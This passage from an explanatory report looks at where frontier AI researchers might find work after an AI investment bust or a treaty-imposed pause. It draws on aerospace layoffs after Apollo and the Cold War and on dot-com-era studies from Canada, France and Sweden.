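# Where frontier AI researchers would go if the compute boom busts or development is paused

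## Who are frontier AI researchers, and what could put them out of work?

Frontier AI researchers are the people who help improve the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term covers both scientists who invent training methods and engineers who keep very large training systems running. Most work for a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and, in China, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their jobs depend on investors paying for ever larger computing systems and on governments allowing the work to continue. If investors pulled out or governments halted the work, thousands of people could be looking for jobs at once, and some of what they know would help another state or a criminal group build advanced AI.

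No compute bust or development pause has yet put frontier AI researchers out of work, and few authors have written about where they would go. Most of the evidence comes from shocks in other fields: the layoffs in American aerospace after the Apollo Moon programme and again after the Cold War, the dot-com crash of 2000, and the collapse of funding for Soviet weapons laboratories after 1991. How far those cases apply depends on what work frontier AI researchers do, how many of them there are, and what puts them out of work.

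### What it takes to build a frontier model

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, attributes AI progress mainly to compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing done by specialised chips, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. During training, the chips adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs (four million billion billion). This figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt frontier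 development.

Data is the material the model learns from: text, computer code, images, and exercises with answers that a computer can check. Algorithms are the methods, such as the internal layout of the model and the rule for adjusting its weights. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need only 1,000 of the same chips in two years.

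People supply the algorithms and make the other ingredients usable. Some researchers propose changes to the training method and test them on a small model, then on larger ones, where many ideas fail. Scher reports that around half of the innovations behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work on fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. But practitioners say they need much larger experiments to find out which ideas are worth keeping. So a researcher who loses access to a big company's machines could still invent things, but would have trouble finding out whether they work at the frontier.

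Training engineers spread one model over thousands of chips and keep the run going when some fail. Data teams collect, filter and increasingly generate the training data. Evaluators measure what a finished model can do, including capabilities its developers don't want it to have. Chip and data-centre engineers design the processors and the networks, power supply and cooling around them. People learn much of this from colleagues on the job, which greatly affects what they could take to a new employer.

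The group's boundary is blurry on the hardware side. It includes engineers who tune chips and networks for giant training runs, but not most employees of chip manufacturers. It also excludes the lawyers and salespeople at AI companies.

### How many there are

Nobody has taken a census of frontier AI researchers. The fullest attempt to count them is a set of rough estimates by Scher and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a treaty body could keep track of these researchers.

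| Group | Rough size | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; in 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI lab put the number he would trust with a very large compute budget below 150 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708; the authors rounded up for companies that publish no such list |
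| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models; 4.8 million students of one online course |

The figure of 5,000 comes closest to the definition above, but it is out of date. It is based on lists from 2025 and earlier, none of them from Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its share sale. Many of those employees are not researchers, but that much growth at one company suggests that 5,000 is too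 low for the whole industry. Conference attendance overstates the number because it includes students and academics who have never worked on a frontier model.

Scher revisited these numbers in 2026 and gave a full range of thousands to tens of millions, with the top end including all software engineers. He calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The calculations in later sections use 20,000, an illustrative number that is within the plausible range and easy to divide. If the true figure is 10,000 or 40,000, the results halve or double. At 20,000, one percent of the field is 200 people, so the critical group of "hundreds" would be a few percent at most. A head count can therefore mislead, because losing track of 200 people chosen at random would be very different from losing track of the 200 who know how to run the whole process.

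All of these estimates assume that humans still do the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect. Automation could put researchers out of work even without a bust or a pause. It would also make each of them less valuable to a new employer with access to similar systems.

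### Bust and pause

A bust is a sharp fall in AI investment that forces companies to cut staff, though the work stays legal. A pause is a stop to frontier AI development required by law or treaty, even if investors would still fund it. Both cause displacement, which means people lose their jobs because their employer or the whole field shrinks, not because of anything they did.

A bust would remove funding but leave the work legal, so researchers who lost their jobs could do the same work for anyone who could still afford it, whether a richer rival, a university or a foreign government. Under a pause, an employer might still be profitable and keen to keep its staff, but neither it nor its competitors could lawfully give them their old tasks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and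 restrict research into better algorithms, though companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that technical experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement".

A pause could also set off a bust. Investors in AI companies are paying largely for models that do not exist yet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. A pause would outlaw that plan while the company still had to pay for computing capacity. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and Scher expects investment in the restricted areas to contract. The extent of the damage is hard to predict, because revenue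 from existing models would continue. But in the bad case, researchers' old work would be illegal, and related legal jobs in AI products or start-ups would be short of money too.

### How near a bust was in late 2026

November 2026 brought some alarming headlines but very little sign of an AI bust. Shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell more than 13% at the opening of trading on November 12 but soon recovered to a loss of about 5%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). The trigger was Huang's sudden departure amid reports about his private life, which had no obvious link to demand for chips. Revell's *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* (2026) reported the same day that analysts still regarded the company as the clear leader in its market. The episode is evidence that AI shares are volatile, but poor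 evidence that investors are pulling money out of AI.

One week later Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The previous record, set by SpaceX, was about $75 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* describes the price as higher than anticipated, despite the upset at Nvidia and worries about an AI bubble. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Investors who paid these prices probably did not expect an imminent bust.

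The case for worry is based on debt and long-term commitments. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system.

Anthropic's accounts show how the pressure might reach a laboratory. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes both the company's business and its commitments as booming. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the share sale at $131 billion. The company's own part of the sale, 956 million shares at $83, adds about $79 billion before fees. The total of $210 billion covers a little over a quarter of the compute commitments, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so the shortfall is not a sign of distress, but it leaves the company exposed if growth stalls.

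Researchers would not necessarily be the ones to lose their jobs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and much of the personnel spending was in shares rather than cash. Dismissing researchers would therefore save comparatively little. But a company can usually cut staff faster than it can get out of a data-centre contract, and researchers have less to do without compute for their experiments.

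For now, companies are competing for these researchers. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that two of Google's most senior researchers announced within one week in June 2026 that they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic: Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, and John Jumper, who worked on the protein-structure system AlphaFold. No news of job cuts or hiring freezes at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind emerged in November 2026, but this does not rule them out at Meta, xAI or the Chinese laboratories. OpenAI did dismiss three researchers around the start of October. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that the researchers allege the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. On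 either account, these were individual dismissals rather than displacement.

### How near a pause was in late 2026

By early December 2026 no government had ordered a pause, but during the year employees of frontier AI companies had begun asking for the means to slow down. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

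Their request was more modest than the warning. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not demand that anyone use them now. Some signatories added comments, and their views varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down the race. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, supported the idea on condition that it be international, and cautioned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

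If the field has 20,000 people and includes every signatory, about 7% of the people a pause might put out of work have asked for the ability to impose one. This is weak evidence that part of the field would comply willingly, since signing required little of them and none was facing unemployment at the time.

Calls for a slowdown grew louder in September 2026. The resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew public attention to AI safety, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The AI Tipping Point*, and company leaders publicly supported a slowdown. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could hold safety talks. A group of chatbot subscribers sued, alleging that the leaders' shared support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal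 agreement on AI slowdown"). By early October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as the leaders of a revolt within their own companies.

Nearly all of this support depends on everyone else slowing down too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will pace its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They wrote in November 2025 that the political will for an agreement did not yet exist. Ten months later, the industry's own leaders were asking for a slowdown, but one expert still thought that getting companies and countries to agree could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders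 are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

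## What happened to engineers when aerospace spending fell after Apollo and the Cold War?

American aerospace shrank after Apollo and again after the Cold War. Each contraction put thousands of engineers and scientists out of work at once, and government auditors and economists recorded what happened to many of them. Like frontier AI, the industry had a few large employers that paid well for rare skills, did much of its work in secret, and got most of its money from one source. That source was the US government rather than private investors, so the analogy is imperfect. It is most useful as evidence of how displaced specialists and their potential employers behave.

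### The layoffs of 1968 to 1972

The aerospace industry suffered from 1968 as the Department of Defense cut its spending, NASA scaled back its space efforts, and the United States began to withdraw from Vietnam. A general slump then led airlines to order fewer aircraft. *Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians* (1973), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, lists these causes.

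Time reported in 1970 that the annual rate of new defence contracts had fallen from $42.3 billion in 1968 to $34.4 billion in June 1970. The Pentagon expected it to fall to $28 billion a year later, which would be a cut of about a third in three years. The number of unemployed engineers rose from 4,000 in 1969 to 29,000 in May 1970, out of 1.1 million in the country.

Later estimates were higher. *Unemployment of Scientists and Engineers* (Fischer and Offe, 1970), an essay for the radical magazine Science for the People, cites a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who estimated that 60,000 engineers, or 6%, were unemployed. By April 1971 the Department of Labor counted between 75,000 and 100,000 unemployed, but that included scientists and technicians as well as engineers. In Southern California, the end of Apollo and of the Vietnam War eliminated more than 100,000 jobs of all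 kinds between 1970 and 1973, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

Even the 6% estimate was close to the national unemployment rate of 5.5% in September 1970. Most engineers kept their jobs, and many who lost them found others. NASA laid off 800 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1970, and Fischer and Offe reported that December that 130 of them, including 30 with doctorates, had not found work. The other 670 had presumably found jobs or stopped looking.

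### Why specialists struggled

The people who struggled most had skills that only one customer wanted. Time describes experts in missile design, spy-satellite control and the behaviour of exotic metals at high altitude. One of them, Ed Spoehel, had worked at the contractor TRW, where he wrote a programming language for controlling spy satellites. After losing his job, he phoned at least 100 companies and got two meaningful interviews. Secrecy rules kept him from explaining exactly what he had done. Confidentiality agreements could put an AI researcher in a similar position, though a rival laboratory would understand the work without much explanation.

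Civilian employers were wary of hiring aerospace engineers. Government contracts had paid for the most advanced parts and tools, so the engineers had a reputation for ignoring costs. Employers also thought the engineers looked down on civilian work and suspected they would return to aerospace at the first opportunity. Some employers were reluctant to hire anyone middle-aged. A few companies said in job advertisements that aerospace experience was "not acceptable".

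The engineers' own expectations made things worse. An official of their professional institute told Time that in the boom years, Lockheed might lay off an engineer on a Friday and North American would hire him on the Monday. So many waited for the next big contract. GAO found that people delayed their search, hoping to get their old jobs back, and resisted related work at lower pay. They were also less willing to move than officials had expected. About half of those who registered with one private employment agency refused to relocate.

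### The Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program

The federal response came after Congress cancelled the supersonic transport, a planned government-backed airliner. On April 2, 1971, President Nixon authorised the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program, with $42 million for two years. The Department of Labor ran it through state employment offices in 14 areas, later 19, with many unemployed engineers, scientists and technicians. The department expected to place about 40,000 people in jobs.

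An applicant registered with a special unit in the local employment office, whose staff looked for openings nearby. They could also search job banks, computerised lists of vacancies in 88 metropolitan areas, and send applicants' details to a Sacramento-based national registry for engineers. If a good prospect turned up in another region, the programme paid up to $500 for the applicant to go and look, and up to $1,200 for moving if he got the job. If he needed training, the new employer could claim up to $2,700 for his unproductive time. A further $2 million paid for a study of which other industries could use aerospace skills.

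By March 31, 1973 the grants and training had reached about a third of the people the department had planned for, and had used less than a fifth of the money:

| Type of help | People expected | People served | Budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job search grants | 10,000 | 4,594 | $5 million | $0.9 million |
| Relocation grants | 10,000 | 1,819 | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| Retraining | 10,000 | 3,952 | $25 million | $5.6 million |
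| Total | 30,000 | 10,365 | $40 million | $7.6 million |

The department reported that 29,855 of 50,424 applicants had received help in finding jobs, 75% of the original target. But the auditors found that local offices had claimed credit for people who had never registered and for others whom they had apparently not helped, so the true number is unknown. No one compared applicants with similar people outside the programme, so it is also unclear how many would have found work anyway. GAO still called the programme "reasonably successful", which seems generous given these problems.

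Much of the failure came from looking for jobs where there were few. Over about five months, the Los Angeles unit contacted some 180 employers, identified 316 openings and made 1,025 referrals, which led to 26 placements. Other agencies were sending people to the same employers, and many of the jobs were not actually available. The unit in Van Nuys, a Los Angeles suburb full of aerospace plants, had 42 listed positions for about 1,100 job-seekers. Yet the local units made little use of vacancies elsewhere. Auditors sampled 50 job orders in New Orleans that had been open for five weeks on average, and for 43 of them found no sign that any unit had referred a candidate. Long-distance referrals could also fail. The Seattle unit made 246 referrals through job banks in two months of 1972 and placed nobody.

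Job search grants seem to have been cheap for what they achieved. In GAO's sample, 42 of 138 grants led to a job, and the average grant was about $200, so each placement cost roughly $660. But the department said most recipients had found the opening through a friend or their own contacts, so some would probably have got the job without the grant.

Retraining worked when people had a job to go to afterwards. GAO followed up 20 people who had qualified to teach high-school mathematics. Two were teaching it, eight had other work, eight were unemployed, and GAO could not trace the other two. The Van Nuys unit did not know that one large school district in the county had 25 vacancies for mathematics teachers.

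The skill-conversion study did better because it first looked for where there was demand. Research teams in 14 cities examined fields such as health care, transport and pollution control, and estimated that these and other industries could create 7,210 suitable jobs in 1972 and 47,800 in the following three years. The National Society of Professional Engineers then ran courses for 11 of those industries. Of the 329 people who enrolled, 302 (92%) had jobs by January 1973, most of them in the occupation they had trained for. However, this was a small group who had chosen to enrol.

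The professionals whom the programme placed usually earned less in their new jobs. Early data showed an average pay cut of about $2,500 a year, or about 17% to 25% for the typical participant, who had earned $10,000 to $15,000. The whole economy was weak at the time, and GAO concluded that such a programme would have a better chance if only one industry were in trouble. An AI bust that also hit software companies and start-ups would not meet that condition.

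### Small firms and Gilinsky's warning

*Aerospace Manpower Transfer to Small Business Enterprises* (Green, 1972), a NASA-funded study in California, examined whether former aerospace professionals could work for small companies, mainly those with 10 to 50 employees. Staff of the consulting firm Ultrasystems interviewed nearly 250 company managers, unemployed professionals, employment officials and others in four counties.

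Green found managers of small firms open to hiring aerospace people, which seems to contradict the hostility that Time and GAO describe. The difference may be partly due to the kind of company, since Green chose firms too small to have a personnel department, expecting them to welcome help with recruitment. The managers were also giving opinions to an interviewer, which is easier than hiring someone. The project designed a matching scheme but did not test it, apart from assisting a few placements as case studies.

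In interviews, many of the professionals doubted they could succeed in a business unrelated to their past work. They believed society badly needed their expertise and would soon want it again, and they preferred technical jobs that did some public good. Green estimated that 10 to 15% were long-term unemployed and that no existing or proposed programme could help them. He also concluded that aerospace technology reached other businesses largely through the people who moved there. If AI know-how spreads the same way, where researchers go will affect who else acquires it, as well as their own careers.

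In the RAND paper *How Shall We Employ the Technically Trained?* (1971), Gilinsky argued that job-matching would not stop the problem from coming back. In his account, high-technology industry had stayed flexible by laying off older, experienced employees and hiring new graduates with the latest training, so each change of direction left another group of specialists without work. The typical participant in the federal programme fits this description. He was between 35 and 54 and had spent 11 to 20 years in a narrow speciality.

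Gilinsky wanted universities to teach fundamentals and leave specialised training for later. Engineers would alternate between work and study throughout their careers, with financial support for those who had families, and industry might guarantee a limited form of employment. He also proposed adjusting the number of graduates to the needs of industry and society, which would require forecasting demand for skills years ahead. The industry contracted again less than 20 years later, which fits his prediction, although the immediate cause was the end of the Cold War.

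### After the Cold War

The second contraction was larger. *A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen, 1999) reports that defence-related employment in private industry fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996. California's aerospace industry employed 376,200 people at its peak in 1988 and had lost more than 130,000 of those jobs by February 1993.

Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of the University of California, Los Angeles, were the first to track what happened to California's laid-off aerospace workers. They used unemployment-insurance data to see how long people claimed benefits and whether they later worked for another company in the state. *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that, of the people who lost their jobs in 1989, half either had no work two years on or had moved away from California. About a third had new jobs,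 often in shops and services, that paid 33% less on average. Only 17% were back in aerospace at close to their old wages.

These figures cover everyone in the industry, not just engineers. The third who took worse-paid jobs earned about $22,000 a year afterwards, which implies about $33,000 before. One engineer in the story had made far more, $60,000 to $80,000. The best evidence on engineers comes from a second group, laid off between April 1991 and June 1992. In that group, 41% of engineers were out of work for 27 weeks or more, about the same share as among workers over 55. A third of the whole group were out of work for more than seven months. Because seven months is slightly longer than 27 weeks, the gap between engineers and everyone else may be smaller than it looks.

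California had a large electronics industry to which displaced aerospace engineers could have transferred their skills, but Thomas and Ong (2002), in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers*, found that electronics employers avoided hiring them. Standard human capital theory, which holds that skills lose value when they don't fit the next job, doesn't explain this. The employers said that habits acquired in aerospace made it hard for the engineers to adapt to the culture and technical demands of electronics companies. Thomas and Ong conclude that work norms and attitudes are part of what a worker brings to a new job. Employers made very similar complaints in 1970. In both periods the complaints came from the employers who rejected the engineers, so they may partly reflect prejudice.

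*The Costs of Defense-Related Layoffs in New England* (Kodrzycki, 1995) studied about 5,000 defence workers who had gone to government assistance centres in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont. Many were unemployed for a long time, and their new jobs typically paid substantially less. Older workers had the greatest difficulty, as in California, but so did people without a college degree, few of whom would have been engineers. College-educated engineers may have had more places to find work in New England, where the economy had been recovering since 1992, mainly in services, while California's was still in poor shape. The sample also leaves out anyone who found work without going to a centre.

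### Was aerospace special?

Some aerospace workers suffered substantially, but on the whole they fared about the same as workers in other durable-goods industries, which make long-lasting products such as cars and machinery. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* (1996) made this comparison. *Special Government Assistance to Defense-Dependent Industry Workers* (1998), a journal article based on that work, used Californian administrative records and therefore questioned whether aerospace workers should have had special government help. *Wage Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, a related RAND paper by Schoeni and Dardia, followed 833,004 Californian workers from 1989 to 1994 and found patterns of wage loss similar to those in other regions and periods.

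The RAND result is compatible with Ong and Lawrence's. Ong and Lawrence measured how badly aerospace workers did, while RAND measured whether they did worse than other workers. In a deep Californian recession, both groups could do badly. RAND's average for all aerospace workers could also hide a worse outcome for engineers. The comparison is still a reason not to blame everything on narrow skills or secrecy, because machinists from car plants were less affected by either problem and did about as badly.

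Powers and Markusen accept the finding but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that if all displaced manufacturing workers did badly, all of them needed individual help matching their skills to new jobs. They estimate that re-employed defence workers typically took pay cuts of 20 to 40%. Because no national sample existed, they combined case studies and interviews, so their estimates are less reliable than figures from individual records.

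These workers received little government help. The federal government assigned more than $16 billion to defence conversion between 1993 and 1997, of which $159 million went specifically to retraining workers displaced from private defence companies. That is about $114 for each of the 1.4 million jobs lost, although these workers could also use general programmes for the unemployed. Some of the training did not lead to jobs. A machinists' union in Burbank, California, won a federal grant to prepare aerospace workers for jobs at electric-vehicle start-ups, but the start-ups floundered after regulators delayed the emissions rules that were supposed to create a market.

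### Where the engineers went

No study gives a reliable figure for the share who stayed in technical work. For the workforce as a whole, the minimum is the 17% who returned to aerospace in California, since others found technical jobs elsewhere. The Los Angeles Business Journal cites a RAND estimate that 15% or more of those who lost aerospace jobs in California between 1984 and 1994 became self-employed. Ong and Lawrence looked for people at Californian companies, so some of the half they classed as jobless or gone may have been working for themselves. The Business Journal article also describes former aerospace engineers applying their software experience to multimedia and the internet in the 1990s. Other engineers left technical work entirely, including some who became janitors in the early 1970s.

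Some physicists moved into finance. A young physicist in 1970 might apply to more than 100 universities and laboratories and receive one offer or none, according to an American Institute of Physics report quoted by Fischer and Offe. In the 1980s investment banks began hiring physicists to build mathematical models of securities prices. Emanuel Derman, a particle physicist by training, left Bell Laboratories for Goldman Sachs in 1985. Careers like his show that mathematical skill can be worth a lot in an unrelated industry, but banks attracted many of these physicists with high pay, and few had lost a job in a mass layoff.

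The Avro Arrow, a Canadian fighter, is a clearer example of what happens to a small elite. When the Canadian government cancelled the aircraft in February 1959, its manufacturer, Avro Canada, dismissed about 14,000 people. Within months, around 30 of its engineers had joined the NASA group designing the first American crewed spacecraft. One of them, Jim Chamberlin, went on to lead the early design of the Gemini capsule. These engineers were about 0.2% of the people dismissed, but they were among those a foreign government most wanted. That government was a close ally, and the work was civilian.

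There is no count of aerospace engineers who joined foreign weapons programmes after either American contraction. The Californian studies could hardly have produced one, since Ong and Lawrence's data, for example, don't distinguish engineers who moved to Texas from those who moved abroad. Isolated cases did occur elsewhere in the field. The Canadian engineer Gerald Bull lost government funding in 1967 for his project to fire probes to the edge of space from giant guns, and he later designed artillery for South Africa and Iraq. One such engineer could make a large difference to a weapons programme without visibly changing the employment statistics.

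## Where did technology workers go after the dot-com crash?

The dot-com crash is a closer match for an AI bust than the aerospace cuts, because private investors rather than a government withdrew the money. In the late 1990s they had invested heavily in internet, software and telecommunications companies, many of which had never made a profit. Share prices peaked in March 2000, funding became scarce, and companies that had been competing for staff began to cut jobs or close. Technology work stayed legal, and other industries still wanted people who could do it.

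American information technology (IT) industries displaced 40,000 to 50,000 workers a year in the late 1990s. The number rose to about 200,000 in 2000 and stayed higher than normal through 2003, according to official statistics in Tambe's *Inter-Industry IT Spillovers After the Dot-Com Bust* (2012). These totals don't show where the workers went.

### Where laid-off Canadians found work

The best evidence on where laid-off workers went comes from Canada. *Life After the High-tech Downturn* (Frenette, 2007) linked workers' tax records to the notices that employers must file when a job ends. It covered people aged 25 to 49 in computing and telecommunications, including equipment manufacturing.

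Layoffs rose most in manufacturing. The share of Canadian high-technology manufacturing workers who permanently lost their main job rose from 1.9% in 2000 to 7.7% in 2001. In Ottawa–Gatineau, where almost 12% of all workers were in high technology, the rate in manufacturing rose from 1.5% to 16%. In software, telecommunications and other services, the national rate rose from 2.2% to 4.2%. Even in the worst year, more than nine in ten high-technology workers nationwide were not permanently laid off.

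Those who didn't avoid one mostly left the industry. By 2003 only 21.6% of them were back in high technology. Frenette lists the industries of the others as shares of those working outside high technology. As shares of all 2,027 laid-off workers in his sample, they come to roughly the following:

| Situation in 2003 | Share of laid-off workers |
|---|---|
| High technology | 22% |
| Business services | 16% |
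| Other manufacturing | 10% |
| Consumer services | 9% |
| Education, health and social assistance | 7% |
| Public administration | 5% |
| Other industries | 9% |
| No paid job in the records | 23% |

The last row is an inference. Frenette found 1,132 people working in other industries, and 21.6% of the sample is about 438 people, which leaves roughly 457 with no paid job in Canada. They may have been unemployed, self-employed, studying or abroad. Frenette writes that about four in five of those who found new work found it outside high technology, but his sample sizes suggest the share was closer to 72%.

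The table probably overstates how many people gave up technical work, because it classifies them by industry rather than occupation. A programmer who left a telecommunications company to run a hospital's computers would count as having left high technology.

About a third of the laid-off workers in Canada's five main technology cities moved elsewhere, and in Ottawa–Gatineau 39% did. Very few of those who moved went to another of the five cities. The laid-off workers seem to have been more willing to move than the aerospace engineers of the early 1970s, but they may have had less choice, because high-technology layoffs had risen in all five cities at once.

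Manufacturing workers who lost their jobs in 2001 and had work in 2003 earned C$11,700 a year less than in 2000, while colleagues who had kept their jobs earned C$12,900 more. Frenette's regression, which controls for age, sex, city, earlier pay and employer size, implies that a layoff cost workers about C$25,400 a year in high-technology manufacturing but only C$8,400 in high-technology services, which include software and are closer to AI research. These losses occurred while the rest of the Canadian economy was still growing, so a bust that caused a general recession would probably cost people more.

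### Why boom-time skills lost value in France

Workers could lose out financially even if they kept their jobs. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) found that skilled French workers who started their careers in the booming technology sector ended up earning less than similar workers who started elsewhere. The study used pay records from 1994 to 2015, which French employers must file for each private-sector employee. It followed people born in October of even-numbered years, about one person in 24.

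The boom mainly attracted young people. The share of new skilled workers whose first job was in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17% to 31%, then fell to 19% after the crash. Experienced workers hardly moved between ICT and other industries.

Hombert and Matray studied managers, engineers and other professionals who started their first full-time job between 1998 and 2001. For each later year, they estimated the pay gap between those who had started in ICT and those who had started elsewhere, comparing people of the same sex, age at entry, starting year and type of occupation. Someone who began in ICT and moved to a bank in 2002 still counted as an ICT starter, so the gap measures the effect of starting in ICT, not of staying there.

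People who started in ICT earned about 5% more than the others at first. Their lead disappeared within a few years of the crash, and by 2015 they earned 6% less. Hombert and Matray estimate that they lost about €18,400 each over the whole period, or 4% of their earnings, with later pay discounted by 5% a year. Controlling for education or region made little difference. The loss was just as large for people who had joined fast-growing companies, and slightly larger for those who had joined French subsidiaries of American firms.

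Hombert and Matray divide the pay gap between the two groups into three parts:

*pay gap = difference in skills gained since starting work + difference in initial ability + difference in what the two sectors pay for the same skill*

To find out which part was responsible, they compared people who had joined ICT before, during and after the boom. The gaps below are relative to similar people who started in other industries:

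| First job in ICT | Pay gap at the start | Pay gap in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | About zero, rising to 6.7% more at the peak of the boom | 6.2% less |
| 1998–2001 | 4.6% more | 6.2% less |
| 2003–2005 | 2.2% less | No significant gap |

Two findings count against the explanation that the boom drew less able people into ICT. Those who joined in 1994–1996, before anyone knew that a boom was coming, ended up just as far behind. Weaker recruits would also have pulled down the bottom of the wage-growth range more than the top, but the loss of wage growth was between 10.5% and about 12% all along the range.

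Weak demand for ICT workers after the crash doesn't explain why the boom-time starters fell behind either. It would also have held back the people who joined in 2003–2005, but they started slightly behind and caught up. These later starters had less time to fall behind by 2015, but that is probably not why they did better, because the boom-time starters were already 5% behind in 2010, after a similar number of years at work.

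The remaining explanation is skill obsolescence, the loss of a skill's market value as technology moves on. If this is right, people in technical jobs should have lost more than managers, and they did. Managers who started in ICT did about as well as managers elsewhere, so nearly all the loss fell on scientists, engineers and other technical staff. Hombert and Matray also found a loss among people who had kept their jobs through the crash. Workers who started in ICT and were still with their first employer in 2015 had wage growth 8.1 percentage points lower than workers who had stayed with their first employer in other industries. Technical workers from the boom years were no less likely to be promoted to management, so a lack of promotions doesn't explain their loss either.

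This is a strong case, but it relies largely on ruling out other explanations, since nobody tested what these workers knew or how useful it still was. The data also exclude anyone with no private-sector wage in France, such as people who had emigrated or become self-employed.

In a later version of their National Bureau of Economic Research study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray (2026) report that easy financing let new technology firms pay the high wages that attracted skilled people. They also report that a disproportionate share of the money went to firms whose workers later suffered the largest falls in productivity. On his website, Hombert adds that the long-run pay loss was concentrated in firms that received a lot of capital during the bubble. Generous funding and high pay were therefore poor signs of how long a worker's skills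 would keep their value. The heavily funded firms may have been working on the newest technology, which then changed fastest.

### Graduating into the bust in Sweden

*How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off* (Liu, 2024) classified Swedish workers by degree rather than first job, so it includes people who trained for the IT industry but never entered it. It compared IT graduates with graduates in other fields who had similar school grades and had attended the same high school and college.

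About 60% of the IT graduates of 2000 worked in the IT sector, compared with about 20% of the graduates of 2003. The pay advantage of an IT degree over other degrees was 27 log points (about 24%) lower for bust graduates than for boom graduates. After ten years the difference had shrunk to 6 log points (about 6%). The early loss may have been larger, because Liu left out people in years when they earned very little or nothing.

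Most of the recovery took place outside the IT sector. Ten years later, the bust graduates were still 15 percentage points less likely to work in the sector than the boom graduates. Those in other industries mostly moved into better-paid non-IT jobs.

People who had graduated before the boom, by contrast, largely stayed in IT but shifted towards lower-paying firms. The pay advantage of their degrees fell by about 15% (16 log points) between the boom and the bust.

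In the Swedish and French studies, experienced workers tended to stay in the industry. The Canadian result appears to be the opposite because Frenette followed only people who had been laid off, while the other two studies included workers who had kept their jobs. Technology workers had a good chance of staying in the industry if their employer survived and kept its staff, but a poor chance after a layoff.

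The studies differ on who did worst in the long run. In France, people who joined ICT after the crash eventually did better, relative to their peers in other industries, than those who had joined during the boom. In Sweden, people who graduated during the bust were still slightly behind the boom graduates after a decade. One likely reason, which neither study tests, is that the French comparison includes only newcomers who got an ICT job when few were available, while the Swedish one also includes graduates who didn't.

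### What other industries gained

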